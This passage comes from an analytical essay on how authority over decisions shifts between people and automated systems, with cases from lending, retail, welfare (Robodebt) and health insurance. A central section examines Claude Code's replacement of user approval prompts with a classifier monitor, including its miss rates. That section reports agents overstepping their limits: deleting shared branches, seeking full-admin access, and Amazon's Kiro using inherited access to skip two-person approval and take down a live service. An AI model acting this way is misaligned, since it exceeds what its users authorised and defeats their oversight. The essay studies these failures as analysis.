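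A record can also go out of date when the program improves. Suppose the bank adds news about applicants' customers to the program's data, and the program now gets the right answer in 15 of the 20 cases where the officer's overrides helped. She agrees with it in those 15, so they no longer count as overrides. Her remaining overrides are 5 that help and 30 that harm, and her success rate falls from 40 to 14 percent although her judgment is as good as before. If the managers respond by abolishing overrides, they lose her corrections in the five cases where she still knows something the program doesn't.

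What the log records also depends on how safe people feel disagreeing with the system. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* describes an experiment in which workers were often penalised for disregarding an AI's recommendation, even when their own decision led to a better result. People who expect to be penalised will override less, even when they have good reason to disagree.

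### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

An American car-parts retailer found a way to see the outcomes of both following and overriding the recommendations of a tool it had built. The tool used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the products. The company wanted to know whether the merchants were protecting their pride or had information the tool lacked.

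Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, in which a company followed merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Because the same kinds of override took effect in one store and not in another, the company could compare keeping a product with removing it, which it could not have done from a log alone.

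The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The average was negative because the vast majority of the parts were mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those. If growth-stage products had accounted for a tenth of profits, the overrides would have had to reduce profitability by about 9 percent on everything else to produce that average.

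The explanation is plausible. A new part has no sales history for a tool to learn from, but manufacturers know early which parts are failing, because owners of cars under warranty get parts through dealers, who buy them from the manufacturer. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers exchange such information all the time. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Managers improved the model's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when under pressure from stakeholders or given the wrong incentives.

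The company could therefore let merchants decide on new products and the tool decide on old ones. George Mason University suggests instead that merchants choose which products to stock and the algorithm distribute them among stores. Either way, merchants would decide far fewer cases than before but keep most of those where their input helps.

Such a rule needs revisiting as products age. A part that the merchants understood best in its first year will have a sales history by its third. Authority over it would then pass to the tool without anyone reviewing the merchants' judgment.

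### Limiting the number of overrides

Sorting cases by type works only if the firm knows which type matters. The firm can instead give people a fixed number of overrides and let them choose which cases to override. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. They randomly assigned each of 553 workers to one of three rules.

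| Rule | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No loss |

Workers who could override freely cut stock, but some of what they cut would have sold. With the limit, they achieved about two-thirds of the reduction without losing sales, because they chose better products to override. The gains were largest among experienced workers and, as with the car parts, for growth-stage products.

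Limited overrides beat the program alone only if people can tell their good overrides from their bad ones. If the bank allowed the loan officer just 20 of her 50 overrides and she chose them at random, about 8 would help and 12 would harm. The bank would get about 896 decisions right, which is better than if she made all 50 overrides but worse than if she made none. She would improve on the program only if more than half of the overrides she kept were right. The vending workers evidently had some sense of when their own judgment was reliable, and it would be worth checking whether loan officers do too.

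Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should spend a limited supply of overrides. Let *V*(*τ*, *k*) be the total benefit a caseworker can expect with *τ* cases to come and *k* overrides left. With *τ* cases remaining, including the one in front of her, she should override if the gain is at least

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1),

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

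Someone who rarely overrides an automated system may be saving the right for an emergency. Suppose she has one override for two cases, and overriding gains nothing in half of all cases and 10 units on average in the other half. Saving the override for the second case is worth 5 units on average, so she should use it on the first only for a gain of at least 5. If every nonzero gain is exactly 10, she will use it on the first case half the time. If nine in ten of those gains are 1 unit and the tenth is 91, the average is still 10, but she should use it on the first case only 5 percent of the time.

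A firm cannot judge how much its employees' overrides are worth from how often they make them. If every gain were ten times larger, the threshold would also be ten times higher, so the ideal override rate would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions.

In the model, the caseworker always knows the true gain and never makes a harmful override, so a tighter limit can only reduce the total benefit. But at the vending company, the limit helped because people made bad overrides without one. A firm setting a limit has to weigh the mistakes it would prevent against the rare urgent case that might arrive after the overrides have run out.

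Pokharel and colleagues examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. Override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and the timing of arrivals could explain this. But if caseworkers are using up a limited supply, a household that arrives on a Friday is less likely to get an exception than one with the same needs that arrives on a Monday.

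Some organisations may not need to limit overrides. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice from a banker and an AI together. The results went against the concern that people in this position override an AI inefficiently. The study also measured how far customers followed each kind of advice. Override logs don't record this, even though advice only helps customers who follow it.

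### Why a firm may leave the decision with a person

The merchants knew about new parts because they talked to suppliers, and they would have less reason to keep doing so if the tool made every decision. The comparison so far doesn't account for this possible loss of knowledge.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that must give the right to decide either to a person or to an AI. In their model, the AI's choices match the organisation's interests more closely, but the person gathers information only if it is worth the effort. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does parts of their jobs.

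Suppose, for example, that the program finds a good decision on some share of loan files and has no answer on the rest. Each of its decisions is worth 100 to the bank. An officer who studies a file always finds a decision that she likes, which is worth 90 to the bank because her interests differ slightly from the bank's. If neither has an answer, the file is worth nothing. To the officer, her own decision is worth 100 and the program's is worth 60. The effort of studying a file lowers her payoff by 30, and she has to study it before she knows whether the program has an answer.

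If the program decides whenever it can, her work matters only for the files it leaves unanswered. When the program answers 60 percent of files, studying one is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 to her, so she does it. At 80 percent, studying is worth 20, so she stops. If she has the right to decide, her work matters for every file. Even at 80 percent, studying a file gets her 100 instead of an expected 0.8 × 60 = 48, and the gain of 52 is well worth the effort.

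| Share of files the program can answer | Value to the bank per file if the program decides first | Value to the bank per file if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 (she studies every file) | 90 |
| 80% | 80 (she studies none) | 90 |
| 95% | 95 (she studies none) | 90 |

With the weakest program, the bank should let the program decide and rely on the officer for the rest. With the middle one, the bank should leave the decisions to the officer, even though the program is better. The program should decide again only when it is nearly complete. Improving a machine can therefore move authority back to a person, which would be hard to predict by comparing their error rates.

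A bank that can choose its program might even prefer the weaker of the first two, since 96 is more than 90. Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude more generally that an organisation that wants effort from its staff may invest less in the AI's reliability or adopt a biased one. An officer who dislikes the program's decisions has more reason to find a better decision herself.

This result depends on the order of events. If the program ran first and passed on only the files it couldn't answer, the officer would know that her work mattered and would study them all. With the middle program, the bank would then get 98 per file, more than under either arrangement in the table. That seems the obvious solution where the software can identify the files it can't answer, but scoring programs typically produce a number for everyone. The bank could also pay her to study files if it could tell whether she had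 done so.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people try less when they have a better AI. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs for a software engineering job and were paid according to how well they chose. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had objective scores. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had help from an AI that was perfect, good or less good, and they knew which kind they had.

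Recruiters with the lower-quality AI judged candidates more accurately than those with the higher-quality one. They also spent longer on each CV and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was very good, apparently because they kept trying to improve on its advice.

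In Dell'Acqua's model, as in Aghion and Tirole's, people stop checking once the advice is good enough, which can hurt the firm. Suppose studying a CV always reveals the right answer, but the effort offsets 10 percent of what the recruiter gains from a correct decision. If the AI's advice on every candidate goes from 85 to 95 percent likely to be right, she stops studying CVs, and her share of wrong decisions rises from zero to 5 percent. She still gains because she saves the effort, but the firm bears the cost of the bad hires.

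The experiment varied the AI's quality but always left the final choice to the recruiter. It supports the claim that better AI can reduce effort, but not the claim that authority restores it, because these recruiters had authority and still relied on the AI. They also had no favourites among the candidates, whereas the officer in the model works hard because she wants her own choice to win. Leaving decisions with people may do more to motivate a merchant who believes in a new product than a reviewer paid for each correct answer.

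### Changing what managers see

A firm can also let people keep their discretion and try to change how they use it. The fashion retailer Zara did this with a system that recommended price cuts for its clearance sales. The system raised revenue by almost 6 percent in a 2008 pilot, but after Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers ignored its advice too often.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) used records from seven clearance campaigns to examine why managers overrode the system. The managers were supposed to maximise revenue but still followed an old rule of thumb about how quickly stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week a product would take to sell raised the probability of a deviation by 2.3 percent. Each extra price a manager had to set raised it by 6.8 percent, which is hard to explain by special knowledge of the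 products. Franchise managers, if anything, relied on the system more when they had more prices to set.

These findings are useful because they cover the causes of overrides as well as their results. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several other cases in which researchers learned why people were deviating and then improved the algorithm, which had left out a cost or an incentive. At Zara the algorithm already had the right goal, so the company changed the screen instead. It first displayed the revenue measure the system was maximising, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. After both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 percent, and overall revenue rose.

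Zara's managers kept the formal authority to set every price, and franchise managers still departed from about 44 percent of the price recommendations.

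## How did approval of a coding agent's actions pass from users to a classifier?

At the start of 2026, users of Claude Code made the final decision on the agent's actions but, unlike Zara's managers, seldom overruled it. By default, the program asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a shell command, a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to deleting a database. By the end of the year, a second AI model checked these actions by default. Figures that Anthropic published during the year make it possible to follow the whole feedback loop.

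### Too many prompts

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of the prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August, it put the figure at 97 percent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", the same loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues warned of.

The approval rate alone can't establish that, just as the loan officer's override rate couldn't show how many files she had studied. The rise from 93 to 97 percent also doesn't show that users paid less attention, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands by August.

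Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that allowed any script in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

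These users had a sensible reason to turn prompts off. Someone who starts a long task and goes to lunch may come back to find the agent waiting for permission to run a test. Vorwerck (2026) points out in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. But with prompts off, the agent decided what to run and nobody checked its decisions.

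### A second model as the approver

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier decides in the user's place which actions may go ahead. The classifier here is an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released auto mode as a preview for its Team plan on 24 March and to all users on 10 July.

Many actions don't go through the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since developers can review and undo the edits afterwards. Shell commands, web requests and other actions with more potential for harm go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If the result is to block, a second pass reasons through the case. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something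 it should block.

Much of the classifier's work is interpreting what the user has authorised. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

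When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The user sees a notification and can approve the action by hand, but the agent doesn't wait for that.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Unwanted actions wrongly allowed |
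|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also misses more dangerous actions. The 17 percent miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

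In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble. It wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. By August, it was comparing the classifier with the average user, who fared poorly.

### The study of 1,053 testers

For the August comparison, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved the command, and Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

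The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
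| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both users and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, so people who review this way add almost nothing as a second check.

The changed prompt, like the planted test files in the loan officer's queue, tests whether people read what they approve. On this evidence, reading the prompt affected the decisions of at most 14 percent of testers.

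The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with fatigue, but those who clicked quickly may also have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, which would exaggerate the decline.

Testers worked in an environment built for the study, where losing a file did them no harm. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know better which files matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than developers are in everyday work. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

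A bigger limitation is that the study measured habitual clicking. No group was told to review carefully or shown only a few prompts. Each tester also saw just one dangerous command, so the average could hide large differences between people. If one tester in ten caught 95 percent of dangerous commands and the rest caught 5 percent, the average would still be 14 percent. The classifier would catch slightly fewer than that careful tenth.

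The study also counted only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The low rate of wrongful blocks in the March tests eases this concern, but those tests used an earlier version of the classifier and the work of Anthropic's own staff.

Evidence from real work also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model review sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, grading the harm in each and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

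Percentages of flagged sessions can also be misleading. If the system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions, those percentages would mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven seriously harmful auto sessions.

### The default spreads

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's paid Pro, Max and Team plans, Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. Willison (2026) writes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic staff had said at a conference earlier in the summer that "almost every single person" at the company already used it.

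Large companies and developers who pay through Anthropic's programming interface at first had to opt in to auto mode. That changed with version 2.1.283, which was out by 28 September. On that date, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default. As of early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users can still choose Manual mode, and their own or their employer's settings can override the default.

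On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The tests behind the August decision covered only Claude Code. An app that sends messages or edits documents can cause harm that is harder to recognise than a deleted database, so the 89 percent figure may not apply to such apps.

Smaller changes have moved approval both toward users and away from them. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), a change on 6 November affects users who have switched off certain data connections to the company. If Anthropic's server cannot check an action, Claude Code now asks these users or refuses, instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. Three days later, Anthropic stopped prompts for actions by add-ons called mods, even where a user's own rule requires a prompt. Rules that forbid an action still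 apply.

### What users still decide

Users pay much more attention to plans than to single commands. In plan mode, Claude studies the project and proposes what to do, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Some users may routinely reject a plan to get another draft, and people who use plan mode probably want more control over the approach than most. But a rejection usually changes what happens next, so users have considerable real authority over plans. This fits the earlier finding that users make most planning decisions but few execution decisions.

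Users also object when the agent stops waiting for their answers. On 1 July, a new version of Claude Code gave users 60 seconds to answer a question from the agent before it carried on using its own judgment. The release notes did not mention the change. Alders (2026) recounts in *Claude Code* that a user filed a complaint within hours, that 384 people endorsed it, and that Anthropic reversed the change on 3 July. Claude compiled most of Alders's timeline, but Alders had seen the 60-second message in his own session. Many of the same users presumably let commands run without reading them, but they seem to think that questions about what they want are theirs to answer.

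Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, according to the September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, though Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. The agent will therefore make some choices between approaches that it used to bring to the user. Anthropic has published no figures on how many.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. This is a safeguard, but it puts the user in the position of Bainbridge's plant operator, who has to take over when the automation fails. In sessions with no one to ask, the blocked action doesn't run.

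Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Administrators can also switch off auto mode for a whole organisation.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A rule that lets a coding agent run Python scripts without asking stays in the settings file after the task is over. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types, allowing an incident to belong to more than one. They found a similar failure in 44 incidents, where permission that a user had given for one purpose had extended into other activities.

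Some of these involved access to information. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them. Others involved actions, as in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally required approval from two people, but the inherited access let the agent proceed without it. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

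Of the 44 incidents, 28 involved agents that took the lead in the work, and 16 involved systems whose users took part at every step. Agents that took the lead accounted for only 242 of all 695 incidents, so the problem looks more than three times as common among them. Wang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because the databases contain only incidents that people noticed and reported, and the incidents involving agents with more independence are mostly recent.

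Claude Code's auto mode addresses part of the problem. It suspends the user's broadest rules and checks riskier actions against what the user asked for in the conversation. But narrower rules stay in force, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode.

Prohibitions, by contrast, can expire too soon. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't send code to the shared server, the classifier blocks such actions until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so the ban may lapse early if Claude Code drops the message when it condenses a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

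Wang and colleagues argue that users need more controls between full delegation and full manual work. Claude Code's "ask" rules are one such control. They let a user require a prompt before every push and leave other commands to the classifier. A user who sees three prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who sees 100.

### A loss of authority, or of a check nobody was making?

Most users had probably lost real authority over dangerous commands before August, so removing the prompts changes few outcomes. Where prompts were already off, the agent had been acting unchecked, so the classifier took authority from the agent rather than the user.

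Moving approval to a classifier can even make the user's wishes count for more. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it. A user who was approving prompts without reading them closely might well have allowed it.

Users may still have lost some control that the tests did not measure. People may refuse a command because it is dangerous, but also because it is slow, takes the wrong approach or touches a file they wanted left alone. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, so it would allow many of the commands that people refuse for other reasons. Suppose a developer is asked to approve 100 commands a day and refuses three, one of them because it is dangerous. The classifier will probably block the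 dangerous one, but the other two will go ahead unless the developer notices and interrupts. Anthropic has not published users' reasons for refusing commands, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Until August, users got approval prompts by default. Now careful reviewers also lose them unless they switch back. Anthropic softened the change by showing users a notice at their first session in auto mode and by keeping the settings of people who had already chosen another mode and declined to switch. A careful user who had never changed the settings gets only the notice.

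The transfer mostly moved a check that users had stopped making, but it also moved some authority that they were still exercising, and that part will become harder to measure. From now on, many of the people who see routine prompts will have asked for them, so their approval rate will be weak evidence about everyone else. The bank had the same difficulty once it stopped lending to low scorers. Anthropic could get better evidence by repeating the study with developers working on their own projects, giving some of them far fewer prompts and asking others to explain each refusal.

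## Does authority go to the machine or to the people who run it?

The classifier that checks Claude Code's riskier actions follows instructions that people at Anthropic wrote. When it became the default in August 2026, authority to approve these actions passed from users to a program, and also to the company that can rewrite the program's instructions. The loan officer likewise lost decisions both to a score and to the managers who chose the cut-off. Someone who wants a decision changed needs to know whether the automated system or the people who run it have more control over the outcome, because only the people might be persuaded by an argument.

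### From the counter to the design office

Public agencies began automating early enough that the process can be traced over decades. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two Dutch examples, student grants and traffic fines, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*.

Officials in the grants department once judged each student's talent and need themselves, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

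Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. To print standard decisions, the department needed standard categories of cases and forms that all collected the same facts, so automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. By 2002, students were increasingly entering the data themselves, and nobody looked at an application unless the student objected.

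This is a reinforcing loop, but unlike the one at the loan desk, it did not require anyone to compare the officials' record with the computer's. Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers increase the pressure to centralise and standardise, which makes the next computer system easier to introduce. Politicians approved the legal changes and the technology spending but never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

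Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and if the driver still refused to pay, a judge decided. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. The law no longer allows a prosecutor to reduce the fine because a road sign was missing. No person looks at the case unless the driver appeals, and few do.

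According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion passed from officials to system designers and the lawyers and policy staff who work with them. These people decide what a vague term in the law means, which definitions to use and which databases to connect. These seemingly technical choices work like legislation. For instance, they built one reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

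That example shows that designers were making policy and that a court could overrule them. Parliament also took some of the discretion by replacing individual assessments with detailed rules, so designers gained power mainly where the law left gaps. Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases. The argument fits best where the law has an "if this, then that" form, because a law that tells officials to weigh several interests is much harder to program.

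The change had benefits. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies finding that decisions were legally much sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily, so an official who accepts the software's output without checking it may be worse than a careful official or no official at all.

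But designers' mistakes affect more people. Suppose 200 officials each decide 500 grants a year. An official who is prejudiced against car owners can harm at most 500 applicants a year, while a designer who puts the same prejudice into the software affects all 100,000. The prejudice should be easier to find and correct in the software, since it is a single rule applied the same way every time. It may still remain for years if the people who could correct it don't want to.

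### Robodebt

This happened in Australia, where the government used tax records to claim back welfare payments under a scheme known as Robodebt. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

Entitlement to the benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

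Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. Her income for the tax year is $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the average makes it appear that she was overpaid $175 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The government then bills her for $2,275 that she does not owe.

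Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

The agency had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but its staff investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for payroll records before deciding that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, the government removed this investigation and left recipients to disprove the debt. Software sent them a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't respond, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software used the average.

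The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced these choices to people. Officials at the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging this way was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal went to Cabinet in 2015 without that warning. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

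By early 2017, many people were complaining publicly. The government responded by making the letters and website clearer, but it kept averaging. These changes were tuning, in the terms used here, but the fault lay in who had to prove what.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 some of its members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. It didn't contest these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were public. The Royal Commission lists the tribunal, the government's lawyers, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

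In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA.

The tribunal had authority over every debt it heard, but none over the rule that produced the debts. Measuring authority by reversing one party's view in one case at a time would miss this distinction. It would attribute nearly all the debts to the averaging formula, because staff seldom looked at them, even though reversing the ministers' view of the formula would have changed all the debts at once. The measure therefore has to cover choices of rules as well as individual cases.

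### nH Predict

The Robodebt inquiry could examine the government's records. In a dispute over an American insurer, the parties still disagree about the facts, which makes it hard to establish who decides.

Many older Americans get Medicare, the government's health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After leaving hospital, a patient may need weeks in a nursing facility, and the plan pays only while it considers the care medically necessary. In July 2019 the company naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth, which bought it the following year. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last.

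Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His family and others sued in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company made staff follow the tool's predictions and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. The health news site STAT had reported that, according to internal documents, managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days (InsuranceNewsNet, *Minnesota judge*).

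One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so managers probably applied such a goal to averages over many patients. If so, staff could give one patient five extra days if they cut a total of five days from other patients' stays. They would have some authority over how to divide the days among patients, but almost none over the total.

UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool's predictions to plan for patients' discharge and to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies.

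Even if all of this is true, the prediction could affect coverage by changing when reviews happen. Suppose a patient stops meeting the criteria on day 12. If the prediction leads the coordinator to schedule a review for day 14, coverage can end then. If it leads to a review on day 20, the patient gets six more days of coverage. The physician would have judged both cases correctly without seeing the prediction. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their clinical judgment to set the schedule, but that doesn't establish how often a different prediction would have changed the date.

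The statistics in the case don't show who decides. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. But naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as the tool, and any of these could explain the rise. UnitedHealth also says it doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If the Senate's figures include those facilities, some of the extra denials were made without a prediction to follow.

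The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90 percent error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. The bank had the same gap in its records of refused loans. A successful appeal also shows only that the denial was wrong, not whether a physician's judgment or a prediction led to it.

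No court had decided that question by late September 2026. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The rest concern the company's promise to its customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed the company to add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action.

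The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does, however, require UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about the tool's goals, including whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board and records, starting before it used the tool, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. It can withhold the source code, the data and the rules behind the predictions. These priorities seem right, because a prediction of 17 days doesn't affect coverage until someone tells staff what to do with it.

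The table shows what would probably happen in each case if one party took the opposite view.

| Whose view changes | Robodebt | nH Predict, if the plaintiffs are right | nH Predict, if UnitedHealth is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's result in one case | The debt changes, unless the recipient can disprove it | Coverage usually ends on a different day | The review date may move, but a physician still decides on any denial |
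| Front-line staff, in one case | Usually nothing, because staff don't investigate | Usually nothing, because staff must follow the prediction | A coordinator can extend coverage and a physician can end it |
| Managers or ministers, on how to use the system | All the averaged debts disappear | Staff regain control over the length of stays | Little, because staff already decide |
| Designers, on how to calculate the result | Debts change throughout the scheme | Stays change along with the predictions | Discharge plans and some review dates change |

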